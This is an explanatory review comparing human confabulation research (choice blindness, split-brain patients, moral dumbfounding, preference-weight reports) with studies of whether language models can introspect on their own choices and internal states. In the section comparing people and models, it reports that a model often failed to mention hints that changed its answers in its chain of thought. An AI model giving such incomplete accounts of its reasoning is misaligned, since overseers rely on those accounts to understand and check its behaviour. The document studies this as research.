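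Independent raters judged the explanations of swapped photographs to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those of unswapped ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the experiment with 80 people, who noticed 27.5 per cent of the swaps. The researchers used computer analysis to compare the wording of 163 explanations of swapped photographs with 228 ordinary ones. They found very few differences, even though they had encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute.

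In their first paper, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people confabulate even when nobody has swapped anything, so that truthful explanation "needs to be argued for". The similar wording of explanations given with and without a swap does not show that they do, since faithful and unfaithful explanations can sound the same.

A swap also tests memory. To notice it, a participant has to remember a face he may have seen for only two seconds, and he has no reason to suspect the experimenter. If he has forgotten the face, he will look for attractive features in the photograph he is holding, and his explanation will be false because he is mistaken about which face he chose. Someone who remembers his choice might still know what drew him to it. But many participants gave confident reasons when they could have said that they didn't remember. The experiment therefore shows that people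 can explain a choice without access to their original reason and not realise that anything is missing.

Choice blindness also occurs with senses other than sight, so poor memory for photographs cannot fully explain it. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then swapped the containers' contents before a second tasting. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

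### Defending the opposite opinion

People can fail to notice when their answers to moral questions are reversed, even though they have had years to form their opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. When participants turned the page, a hidden strip of paper came away and exposed reversed versions of two of the statements beside the original ratings, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. The researchers then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their views. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued clearly for the position they had just rejected.

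The same research group ran a political version during a Swedish general election. They secretly changed people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that the survey placed each person on the opposite political side. Participants noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changed answers, and 92 per cent of them accepted the altered overall score as their own.

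An argument for the reversed statement can't be what led someone to give the original rating, so it doesn't correctly explain that rating. The argument may still be sincere, since many moral and political questions have good points on both sides, and a person who sees what looks like his own answer may recall the ones that support it. Some participants may also have misread a statement the first time, or assumed that they had. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily people can defend a position than of why they held the original one.

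### The split brain

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. After the operation, researchers can briefly show a picture on the patient's left so that it reaches the right half but not the half that controls speech.

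In the best-known case from *The Integrated Mind* (1978), researchers showed the left half of a patient's brain a chicken's claw and the right half a snowy scene, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The first half of this explanation was probably faithful, but the second half was not, because it left out the snow that had prompted him to choose the shovel and invented a connection with chickens. He showed no sign of finding one half harder to give than the other. Gazzaniga proposed that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", which constructs explanations for whatever the person does, including actions that begin elsewhere in the brain.

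We can be unusually sure that the patient's explanation was wrong, because the researchers had chosen both pictures. But the speaking half of the patient's brain, like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, had no access to the real cause. It had information about the claw and the hand pointing to a shovel, but no way to get information about the snow. A person with an intact brain may have a connection that this patient had lost. Such patients are also few, and most had lived with serious epilepsy for years before their operations.

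The case does show that a healthy speech system can fill a gap in its information without the person sensing the gap. It does not show how often ordinary people have such gaps. Johansson and colleagues complain that debates about self-explanation keep returning to patients with brain damage and other disorders, whose claims are often easy to check against the facts. Ordinary explanations are usually reasonable, so it is much harder to tell which are false.

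### Judgements without reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt applied a similar idea to morality. According to his social intuitionist model, which he set out in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and people reason about them afterwards, mostly to persuade others. If he is right, the reasons people give for their moral judgements are often post-hoc rationalisations.

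In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about 30 students. In one story they presented, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of a deformed child or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many dropped their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

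A student who says "I can't explain it" admits that the cause is missing, so her statement is not an unfaithful explanation. A shopper who had said the same about the stockings would have been more accurate than one who praised the knit. Any misstatements lie in the reasons that the students gave first. But a student who kept her verdict after abandoning a reason may still have been influenced by that reason. She may have had another that was enough on its own, just as the applicant would have got her loan with or without the favoured postcode.

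The interviewer's reminders could also rule out harm as a reason only if students believed them. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that many people did not believe the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if an interviewer refuses to count it. Once the researchers excluded everyone who held either view, almost nobody was left who was truly dumbfounded.

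Cillian McHugh and colleagues had more success in *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), which repeated the interviews with four stories. People admitted to having no reasons in 17 per cent of cases and simply insisted that the act was wrong in a further 9 per cent. The effect was real but much less common than its fame suggests, and it varied from story to story.

In a later paper, *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), McHugh and colleagues also challenged how Royzman and colleagues had excluded people. Someone who ticks "it might have caused harm" on a list may not have judged the act for that reason. McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had also mentioned the reason before seeing the list, and they found dumbfounding again. In further studies, few people applied the same concern about harm consistently to other situations.

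Their objection relies on Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it, but checking for consistency applies that distinction imperfectly. Someone who overlooks a risk of harm in one situation may still have condemned Julie and Mark because of such a risk.

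## When do people report their own reasons accurately?

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism about self-explanation, published the year before. According to the summary on PhilArchive, they argue that Nisbett and Wilson used the wrong statistical tests, misdefined causation, left other essential terms undefined, and stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute.

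The most serious charge is that nothing could refute them. They took wrong explanations as evidence that people can't observe their own thinking, and attributed right ones to a shared cultural theory that happened to fit, so no single explanation could count against them. But their comparison with outsiders could have. If people regularly explained themselves better than outsiders who had seen the same facts, the case would be much weaker.

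Smith and Miller also thought the argument protected attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour, from an awkward result. In studies of insomnia and phobias, participants had behaved as the theory predicted, but their own accounts showed no sign of the thoughts that had supposedly caused this behaviour. If people can't report such thoughts, their absence from the accounts doesn't count against the theory. This may explain why the claim appealed to some psychologists, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

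### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a model of how people come up with their answers, which they thought the debate lacked. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to because they hold it briefly in short-term memory. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and people may recall it later if asked the right question. They have no memory of anything they never attended to, so they guess if pressed for an answer.

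Thinking aloud is different from explaining. Suppose a woman adds 36 and 59 in her head. If she thinks aloud, she might say "fifteen, carry the one, ninety-five", which puts into words what is already passing through her mind. If someone asks why she started with the units, she has to find a reason, which may have played no part in how she did the sum.

Having to explain one's thinking can also change it. In one study that Ericsson and Simon describe, clinical psychologists made two series of judgements. Some had to talk through the second series while an experimenter asked for more explanation. They took two or three times as long as colleagues who worked in silence, and their judgements were less consistent between the two series.

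Reports made during a task can match behaviour closely. In an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell (1963), participants sorted picture cards into two piles and stated their rule on every trial. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

An earlier version of this experiment had seemed to show that people's rules and actions came apart, because they placed cards correctly more often than they stated a correct rule. But with two piles, anyone can guess right half the time. If k is the share of trials on which participants knew the answer, then

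share placed correctly = k + (1 − k)/2

After this correction, participants knew the answer on 43.6 per cent of trials, close to the 48.4 per cent on which they stated a correct rule. A rule that someone states beforehand is evidently a good guide to what they will do, though stating it may also have committed participants to following it.

*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during a decision revealed more of its steps than reports made afterwards. However, thinking aloud tends to slow people down, and it can change their accuracy even on simple addition.

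Ericsson and Simon argue that participants could not have answered many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review from memory. For example, an experimenter might tell a participant that he had taken more electric shock than average and ask him why he thought that was. The participant can answer by theorising, and may not realise that the experimenter wants a memory. Other questions asked people how they would have reacted in different circumstances. A student who read about the messy crib has no memory of reading the passage without it. In most of the studies, experimenters also asked the question too late for participants to answer from short-term memory.

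They also point out a neglected detail of Maier's cord experiment. Students who said the solution came to them in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step mentioned it.

This is a good defence of verbal reports as a tool for psychologists, who can choose when and how to ask, but it supports everyday explanations much less. A colleague who asks an interviewer why she rejected someone usually asks some time after the decision and in general terms, and wants a reason rather than a memory of what she was thinking. On Ericsson and Simon's own model, her answer may well be a guess.

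Even a report with few misstatements may omit a cause. The psychologist Karl Duncker thought a record of someone thinking aloud was "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

### What makes a test of awareness fair?

Newell and Shanks set four requirements for a test of whether people know what influenced their decisions. It should be reliable, meaning that the answers aren't affected by things such as a wish to look sensible. It should be relevant, covering only information that bears on the decision. It should be immediate, taking place during the decision if this doesn't disturb it, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. It should be sensitive, meaning that people have the same cues when they report as they had when they decided.

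The relevance requirement is the most contentious. Newell and Shanks imagine a diner whose mother once told her spinach is a good source of iron. She now believes spinach is healthy and orders it for that reason, though she may have forgotten her mother's advice. They think it would be plainly wrong to say that something unconscious influenced her order, because she can report the belief that led to it.

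That is fair to the diner, but the same reasoning would also excuse an interviewer who can report that a candidate seemed to lack political skill but doesn't know that the candidate's accent gave her that impression. So a fair test of what someone was aware of is not always enough to show whether her explanation is faithful.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness have weakened the evidence for unconscious influences, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence that remains. They add that, given how the mind is built, people can probably sometimes use information without being able to report it. In *Authors' Response*, Shanks and Newell note that many other commentators supported their sceptical view.

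### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States, after excluding others for reasons such as inattention. In three of the studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes, with a table listing nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with scores for qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. In all three, participants reported after the last choice how much each attribute had counted.

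Because the attributes varied from pair to pair, the researchers could estimate from the choices how much each one had really counted. In the fullest version of their model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x₁ to x₉ are the home's scores on the nine attributes, and w₁ to w₉ are the attribute weights, each between −1 and 1. The chance that someone picks home A over home B is

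1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β measures how consistently the person picks the home with the higher value. The researchers looked for the weights that best accounted for each person's 100 choices, then calculated how well these fitted weights correlated with the reported ones:

r = Σ(f − f̄)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

Here f is the fitted weight of an attribute, s is the weight the person reported, and f̄ and s̄ are their averages. The table shows the weights fitted to the choices of a hypothetical renter who sees only four attributes, along with four reports she might give.

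| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet | Garden | Correlation with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | |
| Report A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Report B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.89 |
| Report C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.54 |
| Report D | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.94 |

In Report B she overrates quiet and underrates the kitchen, but still gets a high score. In Report C she says the kitchen mattered most, when size did, and her score drops to 0.54. Report A scores 1 even though every figure is too high, because correlation measures only how closely the reported weights rise and fall with the fitted ones. Morris and colleagues therefore also calculated the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

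| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named their full choice method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The average correlations for homes are impressive, but about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute. Such a person gets a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, which most could do. The correlations remained high when the researchers left these people out, so easy cases do not explain the whole result.

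The film results are weaker, especially for the attributes that mattered most. This may be because a film with a good plot probably has good dialogue too, which makes it harder for anyone, including the researchers, to tell which one had guided a person's choice.

### Knowing the weights but not the method

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The researchers considered three shortcuts. A person might choose by one attribute alone or give equal weight to every attribute she considers. She might also note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much, so a home of 2,000 square feet would have the same advantage over one of 1,600 as over one of 1,900. The possible combinations of these shortcuts, including using none, make six methods, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

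Participants did two or three times better than that, but more than half still described their method wrongly. Some of these apparent errors may be the researchers' mistakes, because their procedure identified the right shortcuts for only 80 to 90 per cent of simulated choosers. Morris and colleagues argue that imperfect models add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than the study's figures suggest. That is reasonable, but it would take a great deal of noise to reduce a good score to 35 per cent.

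A person can therefore report her attribute weights accurately and still give an unfaithful account of how she decided. Suppose someone says "I cared most about size, then the kitchen" and believes she traded one off against the other. If she always took the larger home, she may be right about what mattered most to her, but she is wrong about the trade-off.

### Could someone watching have done as well?

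The other two studies tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim about outsiders. Morris and colleagues matched each of 421 observers with someone who had already chosen homes or films. The observer saw the same 100 pairs of options, learned which one the person had picked each time, and clicked on it too. Observers then reported the person's weights and method, and earned more money for more accurate reports. The original participants had no such incentive.

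The observers still did worse. Their average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the correct method. This comparison is better than the one Nisbett and Wilson made with the job applicant, because the observers had a full record of each person's choices and the researchers scored individuals rather than group averages.

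Even so, a participant who scores 0.80 may have inferred some of her weights from her own choices, as an observer would, instead of observing them all directly. An observer can score 0.63 without any introspection.

She may also have known something about herself in advance. If a renter has always hated noise, she can report that quiet mattered without having observed its effect on these particular choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that such prior knowledge explains much, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. Neither result rules it out, because a person can know she hates noise even if she has rented only once or her age and background suggest otherwise. The researchers don't claim to have settled the matter. They propose changing people's choices with subtle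 visual cues that nobody would expect to matter, then asking people how their decisions had changed.

This accuracy surprised specialists. The researchers described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80. Senior academics were furthest off, at 0.32. But the specialists' average prediction for the share of people who would name their method correctly, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right, so they don't seem to have been too pessimistic about self-knowledge in general.

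### An unusually easy task

The experiment gave people several advantages they often lack elsewhere. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report on it. They made participants wait seven seconds before each choice. They also named all nine attributes, so nobody had to work out what might have mattered.

That last advantage limits the comparison with the stocking study. The shoppers failed to mention an influence that nobody had pointed out to them, whereas Morris and colleagues asked people to weigh visible influences. The researchers put the homes and attributes in random order and excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80 per cent of the time. These precautions were sensible, but they prevent the study from showing whether people would have noticed an effect of position.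 Its results are compatible with people reporting visible influences well and hidden ones badly.

The researchers expect people to have more difficulty reporting their reasons accurately when they choose between other people, because they may prefer not to know about a bias or may be ashamed to admit it. A renter choosing an apartment has no such motive to hide how much she likes a large kitchen.

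Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of that spread is noise, because each person's correlation comes from only nine pairs of numbers. Morris and colleagues found no consistent predictor of accuracy among reasoning ability, attention, experience and people's own ratings of how introspective they were. People who feel they understand their own decisions may therefore be no better than others at explaining them.

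### Detecting a swapped choice

Guidance may help people who would otherwise report their reasons inaccurately. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in which researchers secretly swap the photograph a participant has chosen. By their account, participants in the original procedure missed 79.6 per cent of the swaps. When an expert interviewer guided people through a description of their choice, they missed 20 per cent. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with help.

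This is a large improvement in detecting swaps, but people may not have known the reasons for their choices any better. Someone who has described a face at length should remember it better, and could spot the wrong photograph from memory alone.

In *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) looked for conditions that make people accept a false choice as their own. Thirty participants watched a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and chose which to concentrate on, while a program tried to read their choice from their brain activity. The screen then showed the picture they had supposedly chosen, but on a quarter of trials it showed the other one. Participants reported which picture they had attended to and how confident they were.

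Participants' reports agreed with the program 71 per cent of the time after honest feedback and 57 per cent after false feedback. Participants were more likely to go along with false feedback when the brain signals behind their choice were weak and erratic. After false feedback, their reports agreed with the program 46 per cent of the time when they were confident and 66 per cent when they were not.

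The result for confidence is hard to interpret, because the program was right only about 78 per cent of the time in training. When it misread someone's choice, the "false" feedback was true, and a participant who confidently accepted it would count as confabulating. Such errors could have produced some of the confident mistakes, but they can't easily explain the gap between 71 and 57 per cent, since the researchers had fixed the type of feedback in advance. Rebouillat and colleagues checked that the brain signals were no weaker when the program erred in practice, which supports their claim that people rely on outside cues when they have little other information. However, the experiment concerns which picture people chose, not their reasons for choosing it.

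People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 64 people to choose between pictures on a computer and then swapped eight of their choices. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not the participants mentioned it. The researchers also questioned them afterwards and concluded that they had often noticed swaps without reporting them.

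Wider pupils show that a person reacted to something, but not necessarily that they knew what had happened. People may also claim later to have noticed more than they did. But if some participants did know, their explanations were insincere rather than confabulated. Those explanations were still unfaithful, but they are evidence of politeness or embarrassment, not of blindness to their own choices.

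### Conditions that favour accuracy

People report their reasons more accurately when they have few factors to report. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers who selected stocks using eight indicators. The weights they claimed to use correlated only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their selections. People in such studies often overrate minor factors and underrate major ones. But the method may understate their accuracy. A doctor might rely on high blood pressure for one patient and being overweight for the next, because the two usually go together. She would call both very important, while a formula fitted to all her decisions would give each a moderate weight.

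Deliberate choices are easier to report than automatic ones. According to Ericsson and Simon, people who learn pairs of words often connect them through a third word, but they report such links less often after ten extra rounds of practice. As a skill becomes automatic, fewer of its intermediate steps reach short-term memory. A beginner may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert can't, even though the expert makes better decisions.

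People also report their reasons more accurately right after each decision. In a 2006 experiment that Newell and Shanks describe, Lagnado and colleagues had participants make a series of predictions from several cues and rate, after each prediction, how much they had relied on each cue. The ratings agreed well with the cue weights fitted to the predictions, and giving them did not affect how accurate the predictions were overall. Someone who gives a single rating after hundreds of decisions has to summarise all of them from memory.

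Specific questions can draw out knowledge that a general "why?" misses. Newell and Shanks report a study in which doctors looked at 12 charts ten months after making a series of prescribing decisions. Each chart showed how much weight one doctor had given to various facts about patients. When the doctors picked the three charts that seemed closest to their own practice, they included their own 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. But a specific question can also suggest an answer, as the one about the messy crib may have done.

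## How do people and language models compare on the same test?

About 30 per cent of the students who solved Maier's puzzle after his hint said it had helped them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25 per cent of the hints that changed its answers. This similarity doesn't establish that people and models are about equally bad at explaining themselves, because Maier questioned his students about how they had found the solution, while nobody asked Claude what had influenced it.

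The figures also describe different kinds of text. A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud than to giving a colleague a reason when asked. A model's final answer is more like giving a reason, and Young found that final answers mention hints far less often than chains of thought do.

### How much help does the question give?

The hint test is the hardest task researchers have used, because a model passes only if it mentions the hint unasked. A model that would have admitted the influence when questioned still fails. Nisbett and Wilson set an easier task by asking shoppers why they had chosen a pair of stockings. The shoppers knew an explanation was wanted but had to think of the cause themselves. Morris and colleagues set the easiest task, since they listed all nine attributes of the homes and asked only how much each had counted.

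Asking people about a specific factor does not always lead them to report its effect. When asked about position, the shoppers denied that it had affected their choice. The size of a home is an obvious reason to rent it, but few people would expect the position of identical stockings to affect them. To compare people with models, we therefore need to match how obvious the factors are as well as how researchers ask about them.

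A matched comparison would give people and language models the same choices, ask them the same question equally soon afterwards, and score their answers in the same way. Either both groups or neither should be able to look back at what they chose. Researchers would also have to compare the answers with an outsider's guesses, because common sense can be enough to report an ordinary preference accurately.

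### Training random preferences into a model

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the home-rental study. Adam Morris, who led the study of people, also worked on this one.

They invented 100 shopping problems, each with its own character. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. Each character's two options differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave every attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As in the formula for homes, each option's value was the sum of its weighted attributes, and the character always took the option with the higher value.

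Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each character. The training examples included the options and the choices but never the weights.

They then had each model make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights that best explained those choices. These fitted weights correlated 0.84 with the random ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly. Next, they asked the models to imagine making a choice for a character and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without revealing the choice. They asked ten times for each character, each time in a fresh conversation, and averaged the answers.

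| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports of untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reports of untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

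The original models' scores show that common sense was almost useless for guessing the weights. The trained models also could not have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because those choices were in other conversations. They must have learned something they could put into words from training examples that contained only choices.

For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves, so the models could not pass by memorising the answers. They used the original random weights as the correct answers, not the fitted ones. The fitted weights probably differed from the random ones partly because the models still assumed, for example, that most people prefer a larger condo. Training on the fitted weights might have taught the models only to report such assumptions.

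The last two rows cover 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. In one problem, the models chose which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. This part of the experiment is the most useful, because people mainly want explanations of decisions whose causes they don't already know. But common sense is also hardest to rule out here, because a model's idea of what people generally like could shape both its choices and its reports. The models had common sense before the further training too, so the training must have taught them something, but that may have included how to express their assumptions on the researchers' scale.

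### Are the models as accurate as people?

Plunkett and colleagues write that models can report their weights "with similar levels of accuracy as humans". They compare the trained models' scores of about 0.75 with the home-rental study's figure of 0.80, which they call the highest correlation observed in people. But that study's averages ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes. The models' scores fall within this range, though researchers calculated the two sets of figures differently.

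For people, Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results. For models, Plunkett and colleagues put every attribute of every character into a single calculation. Suppose a model reports three weights for each of two characters:

| | Macbeth: weights, then reports | Thor: weights, then reports | Average correlation within characters | Correlation with everything pooled |
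|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pattern, inconsistent scale | 20, 40, 60, then 20, 40, 60 | 20, 40, 60, then 60, 80, 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Right general level, wrong pattern | 10, 20, 30, then 30, 20, 10 | 70, 80, 90, then 90, 80, 70 | −1.00 | 0.86 |

The pooled figure can be much too low or much too high. The error in the bottom row was probably less serious in the actual experiment, because the random weights varied more between one character's attributes than between characters. But we can't convert the pooled 0.75 into the kind of average Morris and colleagues calculated for people.

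Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open-weight Qwen3 models and calculated the correlation separately for each character. Their best model averaged 0.83, about the same as people achieved for homes. However, they had tried 15 training set-ups and chose this one partly for the accuracy of its reports. When they compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, those with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices. The similarity to people therefore holds for some models after some kinds of training.

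Some other differences favoured people. They had just made 100 choices and could infer some of their weights from what they remembered, whereas the models had no choices to remember. Many of the people choosing homes also had only one attribute to report. Other differences favoured the models. People had to rate nine attributes instead of five, and they reported only once, while averaging ten reports from a model removes some of its random errors. The models had also learned from characters who always added up weighted scores, but only 40 per cent of the people in the three choice studies decided that way.

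The most important difference is that a renter reports her own preferences, while GPT-4o learned from 50 examples of Macbeth's choices and then reported how it would weigh condos on his behalf. GPT-4o may have more in common with the observers in the human study, who had to work out another person's weights. The observers' average of roughly 0.63 for homes is between GPT-4o's scores before and after its further training.

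Plunkett and colleagues scored the reports against the models' own choices, not Macbeth's. But a model that reported Macbeth's original weights perfectly, and had no other information about how it was choosing, would still have scored 0.84 or 0.87. The experiment therefore can't easily distinguish a model's knowledge of the character from its knowledge of its own decisions.

A closer comparison would give people and untrained models the same 100 pairs of homes and ask both for their weights at the end. A second model could act as the observer. Neither research group made this comparison, so the claim that models are as accurate as people is still a reasonable guess.

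### Do models introspect or remember?

Someone who says "I'm bad at names" is usually reporting a fact she has learned about herself, rather than something she is noticing at that moment. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) distinguishes such standing knowledge from awareness of one's current state. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their models may have had only standing knowledge, since training on the choices could have given them a tendency to report the right weights without any "looking inward".

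Whether this counts as introspection depends on the definition. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report correctly describe an internal state and that the state help cause the report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require that the report depend on something that isn't available from the input alone, and that the model represent its own state as a state. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number gets too large. The alteration would cause the message, and the message might be right every time, but they would not say that the program was monitoring itself.

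Atkinson and colleagues looked inside a model for evidence that its reports and choices had a common cause. They saved copies of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters at different stages of training. An early copy already chose well, with fitted weights that correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers trained the model only to choose, and it became able to report its preferences long after it learned to act on them.

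A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training one layer at a time, they found that the later copy relied on preference information five or six layers earlier than the early copy did. They suspect that the model can report a preference only if the information is available early enough. To test this, they retrained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that had learned to choose but not to report. Its reports became much more accurate.

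They then trained small add-ons to the early and late copies, each for a single new character, and kept 32 matching pairs. For each add-on, they estimated how much its parts contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so they are better for telling the groups apart than for telling which group a single model belongs to.

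One explanation for the overlap is that some models report accurately for the wrong reason. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a "correct confabulator". Nisbett and Wilson held a similar view of people who explain themselves correctly.

These results suggest that accurate reports often draw on the same information as the choices. They don't rule out memory, since a model that had stored "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" could use that fact both to choose and to report. Such a report would meet Comsa and Shanahan's standard but not that of Singh and colleagues. It would be faithful either way, because it would correctly describe what produced the choice. The difference matters more when the model faces a new kind of decision and has no stored fact to report.

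### A near twin as the observer

Models might also have some ability to introspect without special training. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar. They took pairs of sentences that were nearly the same, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference directly as

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

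where P is the probability that the model would write the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

A model could also match itself better simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles anything else. Song and colleagues therefore included near twins, such as models trained in the same way from different random starting points. This is like the human observer test, but with an observer almost identical to the subject. After accounting for how similar the models were, they found no sign that a model's answers revealed more about itself than about its twin. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

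The models mostly answered the grammar questions correctly, so misunderstanding does not explain the failure. However, when twin models have nearly identical probabilities, it is hard for either to show special knowledge of itself. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by focusing on 294 pairs on which at least a few models disagreed. Their result is evidence against models being able to consult their linguistic knowledge without training, but it doesn't contradict Plunkett and colleagues, who trained their models and asked them about choices.

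Felix Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues reply that general differences between the models may explain this result, and they meant the near twins to control for such differences.

### Planting a concept

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that nobody can set a particular internal state in a person and then ask about it. Psychologists can only influence that state through what the person sees or hears. With a language model, researchers can change the internal state directly, so they know what a correct report would be.

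In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's internal activity when he asked it to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference roughly represented dust. He told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added this pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

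At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, so that it could not have inferred the answer from its own words. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and the injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. As with the hint test, the result depends heavily on how far the question directs attention to the answer.

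Claude might only have noticed that something was odd, not that someone had changed its internal state. To distinguish these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but nobody injected anything. They couldn't get access to the version of Claude that Lindsey used, so they tested open models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both shown a pattern similar to Claude's on the original test, but they often described the misleading prompts as injections. Even when Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection.

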